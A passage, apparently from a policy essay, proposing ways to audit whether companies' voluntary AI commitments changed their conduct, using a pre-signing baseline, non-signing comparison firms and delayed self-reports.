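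An audit could better show whether the commitments changed what companies did by scoring the same companies on the same 30 questions as of June 2023, the month before the first seven signed, and by scoring some comparable companies that never signed. If OpenAI already met 20 of its 25 by then, the commitments could account for at most the other five. Old web pages and papers would supply some of the evidence. Wang and colleagues propose an approach that would be easier for outsiders. Six months after making a commitment, companies would report what they had done to meet it and whether they would have done the same anyway, which honest companies would sometimes have to admit.
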